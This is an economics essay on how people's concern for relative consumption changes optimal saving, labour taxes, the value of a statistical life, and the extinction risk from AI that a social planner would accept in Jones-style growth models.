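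Alpizar and colleagues therefore reported results for both forms in their own survey. They asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to make the same kind of choice, and the mean value of a was 0.45 in the ratio form and 0.40 in the difference form. If individual risk aversion is 2, the same answers imply a planner's curvature of 1.55 in the ratio form and 1.2 in the difference form.

The averages also combine very different answers. About 44% of the students had an a below 0.1. Another 31% had an a above 1, so they gave up more income for relative standing than either form allows. Some students may have followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the society where the grandchild was ahead, to save effort or because it suited how they saw themselves. Such answers are little help in determining the shape of the trade-off, which is where the two forms differ.

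In *Social Utility, Inequality Aversion, and Rank-Status*, the psychologists Cavve, Hurlstone and Farrell asked people to rate their satisfaction with outcomes for themselves and one or two peers, then looked for the model that best fitted each person. The models included pure self-interest, models in which only rank matters, and a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt in which people dislike gaps between their own outcome and others'. The Fehr–Schmidt model fitted more people than any other, though individuals differed widely.

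This gives the difference form some indirect support, since the Fehr–Schmidt model also uses absolute gaps. For a person who is behind a single peer, the model is the difference form on a different scale. But people who are ahead dislike their lead in the Fehr–Schmidt model, so a gain for the peer makes them better off, whereas it makes them worse off in both the ratio and the difference form. The study also did not test the ratio c/C^a against the difference c − aC.

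A sharper test would be whether someone whose own consumption is certain prefers others' average consumption to be certain too, or uncertain with the same mean. With R = 2 and a = 0.5, the difference form predicts that they prefer certainty, because each further dollar that others gain hurts them more than the last, while the ratio form predicts that they prefer uncertainty, because each further dollar hurts them less.

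When Johansson-Stenman and Sterner reviewed the evidence in 2013, they knew of no quantitative estimates of this attitude or of σ. The only limit on σ they knew of came from assuming that people want to consume more when others do, which requires σ to be no greater than R. At R = 2, that limit allows both the difference form and the ratio form. There were more estimates of a, but they varied widely. Surveys averaged around 0.5, one review of the evidence argued for 0.2 to 0.4, and some studies of reported happiness suggested a value near 1. The higher a is, the more the planner's curvature depends on the unmeasured σ.

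## What individuals choose and what a planner would choose

When people compare their consumption with others', anyone who spends more lowers everyone else's standing and has no reason to take that into account. Many economists have concluded that comparison leads people to work and consume more than is good for them. Some have proposed consumption taxes or limits on working hours as a remedy.

Arrow and Dasgupta (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, showed that this conclusion is unreliable. If working hours are fixed, a person can consume more today only by saving less. They will then have less to consume later, when they will still care how they compare with others. Comparison therefore gives people a reason to save as well as to spend. Arrow credits the idea to the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who suggested it to him some fifty years earlier.

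### When the market saves the right amount

In Arrow and Dasgupta's first model, identical households live forever and work fixed hours. The economy produces one good, which households can consume or add to the capital stock, K. More capital yields more output, F(K), but each extra unit adds less than the last. Households discount future utility at the rate ρ.

A household chooses its own consumption c and takes average consumption C as given. The planner knows that c and C rise together. Write U_c for the marginal utility of a person's own consumption, U_C for the effect on them of one more unit of other people's consumption, which is negative, and p for the value, in utility, of one more unit of capital. A household consumes up to the point where

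U_c = p,

and the planner up to the point where

U_c + U_C = p.

When c = C, the degree of positionality is a = −U_C/U_c, so the planner's condition becomes (1−a)U_c = p. For both the household and the planner, p must change at the rate ρ − F'(K), where F'(K) is the extra output from one more unit of capital. The household's path therefore also satisfies the planner's condition if U_c and (1−a)U_c always change at the same rate, which happens only when a is constant.

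Arrow and Dasgupta show in their Proposition 1 that the market path and the optimal path are the same if and only if the harm from others' consumption is the same fraction of the benefit from one's own at every level of consumption. The ratio form and the difference form meet this condition, as does the general function that includes both.

Suppose a person is indifferent between spending a dollar now and saving it, because either would add 100 units of utility. If everyone saves the dollar and a is 0.4 both now and later, each person loses 60 units now and gains 60 later, so the planner is indifferent too. If a is 0.4 now but will be 0.5 later, each person loses 60 and gains only 50. The planner would save less than people do, so the market economy grows too fast. If a falls over time, the economy grows too slowly.

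Arrow and Dasgupta use the result to reconcile two kinds of evidence. Happiness surveys suggest that comparisons matter a great deal. Blanchflower and Oswald estimated from American surveys that raising everyone's income by the same proportion would improve a person's well-being only two-thirds as much as raising that person's income alone, which implies that *a* is about a third. Studies of what households buy have found weaker effects. Proposition 1 shows that people can care about relative consumption and still save as a planner would want.

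### Working hours and corrective taxes

The rat race reappears when people choose their hours and compare consumption but not leisure. An extra hour of work buys consumption, but a share a of the benefit disappears when everyone else works the extra hour too, while the loss from giving up leisure stays the same. Arrow and Dasgupta show that in the long run people work more, consume more and hold more capital than the planner would choose. The market economy ends up too large, but its ratio of capital to labour is the same as the planner's.

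If people also compare leisure, the two comparisons push the amount they work in opposite directions. The effects cancel when leisure and consumption are equally positional, and people work too little when leisure is more positional. Overwork is more likely, because the Swedish survey found income to be highly positional and leisure perhaps not at all.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig calculate the tax that would correct overwork. In their model, utility takes the difference form in consumption, people do not compare their leisure with others', and labour is the only input to production. The government taxes earnings at a flat rate and returns the revenue equally to everyone. When people compare their consumption with others' current consumption, the best tax rate is a. This tax removes from each worker's pay the share of the benefit that would disappear anyway if everyone earned more.

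When the reference is what others consumed in the past, the harm comes later, so the planner discounts it. With β as the weight on next period's utility and φ as the share of the reference level that carries over from one period to the next, the long-run tax rate is

aβ(1−φ)/(1−βφ).

At β = 0.97 and φ = 0, the rate is 19.4% for a = 0.2, 48.5% for a = 0.5 and 77.6% for a = 0.8. A more persistent reference lowers the rate, to about 38% at a = 0.5 and φ = 0.9.

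Leaving people untaxed does less harm when curvature, γ, is higher. At a = 0.5, β = 0.97 and φ = 0, people with γ = 1.5 would work about 56% more than the planner would choose, and Ljungqvist and Uhlig put the loss at 7.8% of consumption. At γ = 5, people would work about 14% too much, and the loss is 2%. The best tax rises in booms, to restrain consumption that would raise everyone's future standard, and falls in recessions. But varying the tax adds almost nothing to welfare compared with keeping it at its long-run rate.

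An earlier version, Ljungqvist and Uhlig (1998), used parameter values that Campbell and Cochrane had chosen to explain asset prices and found that the tax would have to be around 50%. That figure depends on a strong external habit and on people not comparing their leisure with that of others.

### Hidden goods, wealth and foreigners

People can compare only what they can see, so Quintana-Domeque and Turino (2013), in *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*, add a second good, x, which others cannot observe. If both goods cost the same, people divide their money so that U_c = U_x, while the planner would set U_c + U_C = U_x. These conditions differ whenever others' visible consumption does any harm, and people then buy too much of the visible good and too little of the hidden one, even when their hours are fixed.

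The size of the problem depends on how much of consumption is visible. Quintana-Domeque and Turino cite an estimate that visible goods make up 12% of American spending. The estimate counts clothing, jewellery and cars, but not houses, because people can't show a house to strangers wherever they go. Suppose people have log utility over visible and other goods, with weights that lead them to spend 12% on visible ones. If a is 0.5 for visible goods and zero for the rest, the planner would have them spend 6.4%. This overspending on visible goods counts against Arrow and Dasgupta's claim that the market can reach the optimum, but it has little bearing on growth. In Quintana-Domeque and Turino's model with fixed working hours, the market economy has exactly as much capital in the long run as the planner would choose.

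Comparisons of wealth can distort growth. In *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy*, Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2021) model people who compare both their consumption and their wealth with those of others. If people compare themselves only with others in their own country, and wealth is more positional than consumption, they save too much and the economy grows too fast, which a tax on capital income can correct. If wealth and consumption are equally positional, the two distortions cancel.

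People may also save too little. In *The Relative Income Hypothesis*, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2011) replace households that live forever with overlapping generations, and find that comparison makes people consume too much, work too much and save too little. Comparison alone therefore does not imply that growth is too fast, because the direction of the error depends on what people compare and how far ahead they plan.

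### Why growth rates do not reveal comparison

Turri proves a related result for models in which growth continues forever. The simplest is the AK model, where output is A times the capital stock, so extra capital never becomes less productive. After depreciation at rate d, each unit of capital earns r = A − d. A household that can save at this return plans its consumption so that marginal utility falls at rate r − ρ.

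In the ratio form, if everyone's consumption grows at rate g, an individual's marginal utility falls at the rate γg, with γ = a + (1−a)R as before. Setting γg equal to r − ρ gives

g = (r − ρ)/γ.

The planner's marginal utility is 1−a times the individual's at every date, so it falls at the same proportional rate, and the planner chooses the same growth rate as individuals do. An economy would also grow at this rate if people had ordinary CRRA utility with curvature γ and didn't compare their consumption with others'.

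Comparison can still change growth, but the planner would want the change too. With r = 5%, ρ = 1% and R = 2, consumption grows at 2% a year without comparison and at 2.7% when a = 0.5, because γ falls from 2 to 1.5.

Turri calls this a folk theorem because it was already implicit in work by Carroll, Overland and Weil around 2000. The theorem also holds in standard models in which growth comes from inventions, since preferences enter those models only through the rate at which marginal utility falls. In these models, market growth can be too slow or too fast for other reasons, and comparison neither adds to those effects nor offsets them. The theorem fails if a rises with consumption, as it does in Turri's second model.

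### Why the constant matters for extinction

The constant 1−a drops out of saving decisions, but not out of a choice between growth and survival, which sets marginal utility against the level of utility. In Jones's simple model, it shrinks the gain from running the AI for another year and leaves the expected loss as it was. The planner continues as long as

g × (1−a) × c^(1−γ) > δ × u.

Dividing through by marginal utility gives

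planner's v = individual v / (1−a).

If v is 6 for an individual, it is 9 for the planner when a = 1/3 and 12 when a = 0.5. A v of 12 is above Jones's ratio of 10 for a 1% yearly risk, so a planner with a = 0.5 would never switch the AI on.

Two societies can have the same interest rate, growth rate and individual v of 6 but differ in how much people compare themselves with others. In the first, people make no comparisons and have a curvature of 1.5. In the second, R = 2 and a = 0.5, so γ is also 1.5. Nobody could distinguish the two societies by their saving or growth, yet when everyone's consumption changes together, a year of life is worth twice as much consumption in the second. Estimates of a therefore have to come from other evidence, such as surveys.

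Survival plays the same role here as leisure does in the overwork result. People give it up for consumption, which loses part of its benefit when others consume more too. A year of life, by contrast, is assumed to be worth as much to them whether or not their neighbours are also alive. This assumption is plausible but not certain, and the Swedish survey gives it some support, since car safety, like leisure, seemed to be hardly positional.

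The adjustment is much smaller if people compare only the visible goods in the 12% estimate. Even if those goods were entirely positional, only 12% of the benefit from shared growth would disappear, and the planner's v would be 6.8. Estimates of a from surveys about total income are much higher. Which estimate is closer to the truth matters far more for extinction than for saving.

Some philosophers and economists object that a planner should not count envy at all. Aronsson and colleagues model such a planner as a government that gives no weight to relative standing. Ignoring standing makes no difference for uniform growth, because nobody's standing changes. A planner who ignores standing and one who respects it both count only the remaining share, 1−a, of the benefit.

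Who receives the growth matters more. A person who would get rich alone compares the risk with their individual v, so they would accept a larger risk than someone whose neighbours would get rich too. The same holds for countries. Suppose a = 0.5 and half of people's comparisons are with foreigners. If only one country would get richer, its government would count the gain in standing over foreigners as a benefit. The government's v would be 8, compared with 12 for a planner who considered everyone.

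### Other people's consumption or one's own past

Whether v needs adjusting also depends on whether the reference is external or internal. An external reference creates an externality, a harm that people impose on others and do not bear themselves. An internal habit harms the same person later. Arrow and Dasgupta note that a rational household would take this into account, so no corrective tax is needed.

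The value such a person places on their own safety already reflects habit. They know that part of the pleasure of extra consumption will fade as they get used to it, so they ask for more of it in return for a given risk of death. If all comparison is of this kind, the observed v of 6 is the right value for the planner. If people fail to foresee how they will adapt, the observed v is too low, just as it is with an external reference. Turri points out that the mathematics is the same in both cases, although the first is an individual's mistake and the second is a failure of coordination among people who may each be rational.

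Most researchers who estimate habit assume the difference form, usually with the previous period's consumption as the reference. They look for signs that consumption adjusts slowly, for example that fast growth in one period predicts fast growth in the next. The strength of habit is the share of the reference that people subtract from their consumption. *Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015) collects 567 estimates of this share from 69 studies, and the table gives the average.

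| Data | Internal habit | External habit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual households | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Whole economies | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| All estimates | 0.27 | 0.66 |

External habit was still about 0.2 stronger after the researchers controlled for differences in data and method, and they concluded that keeping up with the Joneses is the main source of habit. If they are right, most of the adjustment to v is needed. An external strength of 0.40 would raise the planner's v from 6 to about 10, and 0.71 would raise it to about 21, if we ignore the delay before the reference catches up.

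One reason to doubt that conclusion is that only 36 of the estimates measure external habit in household data. Another is that most studies estimate one kind of habit and leave out the other, so their estimates may include some of the effect of the kind they omit. The published version, *Habit formation in consumption* (Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017), covers 597 estimates from 81 studies, and its abstract no longer lists the gap between external and internal habit among the findings. The gap between kinds of data remains, with an average estimate of 0.6 for whole economies and 0.1 for households. Anything else that makes national consumption slow to adjust could look like habit in the aggregate figures. The low household estimates do not rule out that people compare their consumption with others', because a reference level that moves immediately with others' consumption need not make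 anyone's spending adjust slowly.

In *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, Ravina estimated both kinds of habit together for a representative sample of American credit-card holders. External habit had a strength of 0.290 and internal habit 0.503, the reverse of the ranking in the 2015 survey of studies. The planner's correction can still be large when external habit is the weaker of the two. If people subtract both references from their consumption, and discounting is ignored, an extra dollar brings a far-sighted person 49.7% of its immediate benefit once they are used to it, but only 20.7% if everyone else has an extra dollar too. The planner's v would then be 2.4 times the individual's, or about 14 instead of 6. Correcting for external habit alone would give only about 8.5.

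## The extinction risk worth accepting under each form

Comparison changes two inputs to Jones's models, the planner's curvature (γ) and today's value of a year of life (v). The cutoffs in this section are new calculations from his formulas and do not appear in his papers. They keep his other assumptions, including growth of 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and a net discount rate (r) of 2%.

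With comparisons, the utility of a year alive is

u = ū + (c/C^a)^(1−R) / (1−R) in the ratio form, and

u = ū + (c − aC)^(1−γ) / (1−γ) in the difference form, with a logarithm when γ = 1.

Every result below depends on the assumption that others' consumption, C, appears in the second term but not in ū. Richer neighbours then make a person enjoy their own consumption less but do not change the constant value of being alive. Under this assumption, the planner's v is the individual's v divided by 1−a, as before.

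With R = 2 and a = 0.5, γ is 1.5 in the ratio form and 1 in the difference form. The table gives the accepted risk if the observed v of 6 is already the planner's, and also if it is an individual's, in which case the planner's v is 12. The last two rows use the difference form but keep the planner's γ at 2, which requires R = 4.

| Utility function | γ | Planner's v today | Simple model, 1% yearly risk | One-time risk for 10% growth | One-time risk for infinite consumption |
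|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 2 | 6 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Ratio form | 1.5 | 6 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Ratio form | 1.5 | 12 | 0 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Difference form | 1 | 6 | 33% | 36% | 100% |
| Difference form | 1 | 12 | 0 | 23.5% | 100% |
| Difference form, γ kept at 2 | 2 | 6 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Difference form, γ kept at 2 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

A cutoff of 100% means the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. For 10% growth, the cutoffs range from about half to more than seven times Jones's 4.9%.

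The zeros in the simple model depend on the yearly risk of 1%. With v at 12, the break-even risk is about 0.83% a year. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, all three planners would run the AI. Without comparisons, the planner stops after 11 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 5.3%. In the ratio form, with v at 12, the planner stops after 9 years and accepts 4.4%. In the difference form, the planner stops after 80 years, when people are about 3,000 times richer, and accepts 33%.

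A planner with the difference form and a v of 12 can refuse a 1% yearly risk yet accept a one-time risk of 23.5%, because each extra year of fast growth in the simple model brings another 1% chance of extinction, while taking the risk once in the one-time model secures fast growth forever.

### Why comparison can raise or lower the accepted risk

Suppose the individual's v is 6. With R = 2 and today's consumption equal to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c without comparisons. In the ratio form with a = 0.5, it is 7 − 1/√c when everyone consumes the same amount. In both cases, today's utility is 6, one seventh below the maximum of 7.

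The societies differ in how fast growth shrinks this shortfall. In the ratio form with R = 2, it shrinks at the rate (1−a)g. Without comparisons, that is 2% a year under ordinary growth and 10% a year under AI growth. At a = 0.5, the rates are 1% and 5%, and at a = 0.9 they are 0.2% and 1%. The shortfall summed over all future years, discounted at 2%, is 1/(0.02 + (1−a)g). The table shows this total with and without AI, and the resulting cutoffs.

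| a | Total shortfall, ordinary growth | Total shortfall, AI growth | Gain from AI | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 12.1 | 3.8% | 13.0% |

At a = 0.5, ordinary growth leaves more of the shortfall for AI to make up, so the planner accepts a larger risk than without comparisons. At a = 0.9, the planner accepts a smaller risk, because even 10% growth makes people better off so slowly that much of the benefit comes too late to matter a lot. With 10% growth, the largest risk the planner accepts peaks at about 5.7% when a is slightly below 0.6, and falls below Jones's 4.9% once a exceeds about 0.83.

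For infinite consumption, the cutoff in the ratio form rises with a towards a seventh, or 14.3%, then drops to zero at a = 1, when people care only about relative consumption. For any a below 1, infinite consumption takes everyone to the ceiling, however little they gain from each shared doubling. The cutoff for 10% growth is the better guide because it reflects the main effect of comparison, which is that finite growth does less for people.

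Under the difference form, the cutoff depends much more strongly on a, because comparison lowers γ by more. If R stays at 2 and the individual's v at 6, the cutoff for 10% growth is 7.1% at a = 0.2 and 23.5% at a = 0.5. From a = 0.6 upwards, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. At a = 0.6, γ is 0.8, so 10% growth eventually raises utility by about 2% a year. Discounting shrinks utility at the same rate, so the total over all future years is infinite.

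The difference form implies that a society should take almost any risk of extinction for growth, even when 60% of what people get from an extra dollar comes from having more than others. This is hard to believe, and it depends on applying the same R and a to people millions of times richer than anyone alive. The surveys and gambles used to estimate R and a involve incomes close to today's, so they give little support to the difference form for people that rich.

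Whether comparison raises or lowers the cutoff for accepted risk also depends on what the modeller holds fixed. If the modeller starts from individual risk aversion, they have to lower γ to allow for comparison, which raises the cutoff. If they take γ from saving, comparison changes only v and can only lower the cutoff. With γ at 2 and an individual v of 6, the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.6% at a = 0.5 in both forms.

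The form of comparison matters less if AI also lengthens life. If AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality, Jones's cutoff without comparisons is 29%. With a = 0.5 and a planner's v of 12, it is 30% in the ratio form and 48% in the difference form. Even a planner for people who cared only about relative consumption, and so gained nothing from growth, would accept a 25% extinction risk to halve mortality. Under the assumption about ū, extra years of life keep their full value when everyone gets them.

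### What wages reveal about the value of life

Most of the difference between the rows of the first table comes from γ and from whether 6 is the individual's v or the planner's. For American figures, the second question is mostly about wages, because economists infer how much money workers would give up for safety from how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Frank and Sunstein, 2001) argues that this method undervalues safety, because a worker who gives up pay for a safer job also earns less relative to other people. In its example, two workers each choose between a safe job at $300 a week and a risky one at $350. Safety is worth $100 a week to each. Earning more than the other worker is worth another $100, and earning less is as bad as losing $100.

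If both workers take the safe job, each has the equivalent of $400. If both take the risky job, each has $350. But if only one takes the risky job, that worker has $450 and the other has $300. Each does better with the risky job whatever the other chooses, so both take it and end up with $350. An economist who saw them give up safety for $50 would conclude that they valued it at less than $50, when they value it at $100.

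To correct for this, Frank and Sunstein take a measure of how much people compare themselves with others from a Dutch study, in which a family needed about 3.3% more income to make up for a 10% rise in everyone else's. This corresponds to a = 1/3. They estimate that a worker who would pay $1,000 a year for a small reduction in the risk of death would pay about $333 more if everyone else paid too.

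That correction is too small, because it counts only the first round. If everyone also pays the extra $333, nobody falls behind by paying it, so each person would be willing to add another $111, and then $37, and so on. The payments add up to $1,500, which is $1,000 divided by 1−a, so the correction should be 50% instead of 33%.

Coworkers make the correction smaller. A firm usually provides the same safety to everyone who does the same job, so a worker who accepts lower pay for safety does not fall behind colleagues who have accepted it too. Wages then measure something between the individual's v and the planner's. If coworkers make up a share s of the people with whom a worker compares, then

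planner's v = observed v × (1 − as) / (1 − a).

Frank and Sunstein assume that s is a half and halve their correction to 17%. With a at a third, the formula gives 25%.

Their other estimate of a comes from pay within firms. Estate agents in their data earned 70 cents more for each extra dollar they brought in, while research chemists earned less than 9 cents more. Frank and Sunstein suggest that chemists, who work closely together, accept flatter pay partly because the most productive enjoy being ahead and the least productive need compensation for being behind. They assume that estate agents do not care about their rank among colleagues, and attribute the agents' missing 30 cents to other causes. Adding the same 30 cents to the chemists' share brings it to about 40 cents of each extra dollar, which implies an a of 0.6. Both their calculation and the formula above then give a correction of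 75%.

This is thin evidence for such an important number, because chemists and estate agents differ in many ways besides how closely they work with colleagues, and any of these could flatten chemists' pay. Frank and Sunstein call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. They concluded that the American government should raise its value of a statistical life from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million. Fixing the lower correction raises the bottom of that range to $5 million.

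Corrections of 25% and 75% raise Jones's v of 6 to a planner's v of 7.5 and 10.5. In the ratio form with R = 2, the cutoffs for 10% growth rise from 4.9% without comparisons to 6.4% and 7.8%, because the comparisons that raise v also lower γ. If γ stays at 2, the higher value of life lowers the cutoffs to 4.0% and 2.9%.

The corrections also assume that people do not compare their safety with others'. Frank and Sunstein acknowledge that people may do so to some extent, since a risk at work is likely to seem less objectionable where similar risks are common. If a share b of the benefit of safety comes from being safer than others, and wages do not reflect the coworker effect at all, the planner's v is the individual's multiplied by (1−b)/(1−a). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the planner's v is 9, compared with 12 when b = 0. If safety is as positional as consumption, the two effects cancel and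 the planner's v is 6, the same as the individual's. Frank and Sunstein expect b to be well below a, because people can see a neighbour's car more easily than the neighbour's risk of dying at work.

Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, replied that relative position should not affect the valuation of regulations at all. In *Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Kniesner, 2005), they matched American workers' pay with the death rates in their industries and occupations, then added each worker's place in their state's wage distribution to the equation. This lowered the estimated value of a statistical life by 25–33%, whereas Frank and Sunstein had argued for raising it.

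Taken at face value, such a reduction would lower v from 6 to between 4 and 4.5, and raise the cutoff without comparisons from 4.9% to between 6.3% and 6.9%. But the test does not measure what workers would pay for safety if everyone else paid too. A worker's rank is also calculated from the same wage that the equation is meant to explain, so controlling for rank can absorb part of the extra pay for dangerous work whether or not workers care about rank. The result shows that wage-based estimates are sensitive to how economists control for position, but it is weak evidence that a is zero.

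### How the survey question affects the answer

A survey can ask for the planner's v directly. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *When the Joneses' consumption hurts*, found that the way a survey asks people to value a public good determines how a government should adjust their answers for social comparison. Their later work on long-lasting public goods explains how the adjustment differs with the question.

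Researchers can ask people what they would pay if nobody else's consumption changed, or how they would vote in a referendum on a programme for which everyone would pay the same tax. Suppose a = 0.5 and a person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying if nobody else's consumption changed. That implies a value of a statistical life of $10 million and a v of 6. In the referendum, the same person would vote for a tax of up to about $2,000, because nobody would fall behind if everyone paid. A $2,000 tax implies a value of a statistical life of $20 million and a v of 12.

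Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman show that a government should divide answers to the first question by 1−a but leave answers to the referendum question unchanged, because dividing those too would count comparison twice. This holds exactly when everyone is equally positional and compares only with others' present consumption. If the people who value the programme most are also the least positional, the average referendum answer is too low, because when everyone pays the tax, each dollar lowers the well-being of less positional people more.

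If people compare their consumption with that of others, they should therefore be willing to pay more for safety through a tax on everyone than when they buy it alone. Surveys about road safety often find the opposite. Andersson and Lindberg (2009) found that people would pay significantly less for a public safety measure than for a private device, even though they were willing to pay for the safety of their children, relatives and friends. *The value of mortality risk reductions* (Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen, 2016) lists several other traffic studies with similar results, but also two studies of health programmes in which people would pay more for the public version.

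These results do not show that people ignore their relative position, because private and public safety differ in other ways. As Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues point out, a safer road may have a lower speed limit, which makes journeys longer, while a safety device in a car may only make an accident less harmful. Some people may also distrust public provision.

Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues tested another explanation in a 2013 experiment with a Danish internet panel. People chose between ten-year road safety programmes that would cut the yearly risk of death, then about 4 in 100,000, by between 1 and 3 in 100,000. One group considered programmes funded by a uniform tax. Another read that everyone else would pay exactly what the programme was worth to them. People were willing to pay less under the uniform tax. Respondents also thought that other people valued safety less than they did. The researchers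 suggest that people are willing to pay less under a uniform tax because they do not want to force others to pay more than the safety is worth to them.

Other people pay in both versions of the experiment, so the difference between the results provides little evidence about comparison. It does show that a referendum answer can understate the planner's v for reasons unrelated to relative position. A cleaner test of comparison would offer the same device from the same provider and vary only whether everyone else must also pay for one.

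Published averages mix the two kinds of question. According to the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, surveys that ask people directly what they would pay may describe either a private good or a public programme. Such surveys give values of a statistical life (VSL) about $1.8–2.5 million lower than wage studies do, according to the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*. If many of the surveys used the referendum question and comparison with others were the main influence on the answers, their values should be higher than those from wage studies. Because the averages do not separate the two questions, a modeller who takes v from them cannot tell whether to divide it by 1−a. American wage-based values are closer to the individual's v, so making some upward correction to Jones's 6 is more defensible than making none, though its size is uncertain.

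The same OECD data bear on γ. If remaining years are fixed and everyone's consumption rises by 1%, the models imply that the value of a statistical life rises by γ + 1/v per cent, where v is the planner's. Without comparisons, the rise is 2.2% at γ = 2 and 1.2% under log utility. With R = 2, a = 0.5 and a planner's v of 12, the rise is 1.6% in the ratio form and 1.1% in the difference form.

In most of the OECD's main models, the value of life rises 1.0–1.1% for each 1% rise in income per person. That fits a γ near 1, and so the higher cutoffs, better than Jones's preferred range of 2 or more. It can't be used to choose between the difference form and log utility without comparisons, whose cutoffs for 10% growth are 23.5% and 36%. The estimate also comes mainly from differences between countries, which vary in much besides income. A planner considering AI needs to know how the value of life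 changes as one society grows richer, and the OECD's estimate of that change is too imprecise to rule out any of these figures.

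## Spending on safety as consumption grows

An extinction cutoff tells a planner when to refuse a risk of fixed size. A society can also pay to make the risk smaller, by funding safety research or by giving up profitable but dangerous uses of a technology. How much it should pay depends on v, which changes as people get richer. For each 1% rise in everyone's consumption, v rises by about

γ − 1 + 1/v per cent.

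When v is 6, a 1% rise in consumption raises v by 1.17% at γ = 2 and by 0.17% under log utility. A tenfold rise in consumption raises v from 6 to 69 at γ = 2 but only to 8.3 under log utility.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this effect to explain how humanity could survive dangerous technology in the long run. In their model, technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. A planner chooses the share x of this potential that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning risky methods of production. The yearly risk of extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, is

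δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. Since α is positive, new technology raises the risk if x stays the same. A 1% cut in consumption lowers the risk by β per cent.

The planner cuts consumption until the utility lost equals the utility gained from the lower risk. Rearranging this condition gives a yearly risk of 1/(βV), where V is the value of humanity's whole future, measured in years of current consumption. If β is 2 and the future is worth 200 years of consumption, the planner tolerates a yearly risk of 0.25%.

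In a poor society V is small and the risk is lower than the planner would tolerate, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the risk rises with technology. As society gets richer, V grows and the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety. The risk then falls, although consumption keeps growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

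They illustrate it with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year. The planner spends nothing on safety for about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. The late start depends heavily on β, which they set at 2 to make the illustration clear. They calculate that β is at least 87 for the first dollars spent, using Shulman and Thornley's estimates of what well-chosen safety projects could achieve. At that value, the planner would already be spending on safety.

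### When the risk falls fast enough

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. In this model, that requires β > α. Otherwise people could not reduce the risk even by holding consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety.

Survival also requires γ to be greater than 1. Utility then has a ceiling, so the future cannot become infinitely valuable, but the utility people lose by giving up 1% of their consumption keeps shrinking. The planner buys more and more safety, and the risk eventually falls at a constant rate of

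g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

which is 0.4% a year in the illustration. Under log utility the risk also falls towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. That is too slow, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. When γ is below 1, the yearly risk settles at a positive level and never goes away.

Technology must also keep advancing. If it stopped, the yearly risk would stay constant and a catastrophe would again be certain. Faster growth makes survival more likely in this model because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Moving technology forward by ten years at once would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

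This is a weak argument for speeding up AI in particular. The result applies when all technologies advance together and the planner regulates them well. It may not hold if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than living with existing ones. In Jones's models of AI, the danger comes from development, and the speed of progress does not change the total risk.

The planner is also willing to pay more for safety when it expects a long future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that extinction risk makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. For example, at a discount rate of 2%, a constant stream of utility is worth 50 times its yearly amount. If people also face a 2% yearly risk of extinction that they cannot avoid, it is worth only 25 times that amount, and surviving this year is worth half as much. A society that expects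 the danger to pass, as in the Kuznets curve, has more reason to pay for safety now.

### How much to spend on AI risk now

Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing AI risk over the next decade or so. He was struck by the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then extinction either happens or doesn't. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

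s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

In the full model, safety spending becomes less effective as it increases. Jones assumes an initial extinction risk of 1%, of which spending can remove at most half. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as the present one.

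Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they measure how robust the case for spending is to his assumptions, not how likely it is to be right.

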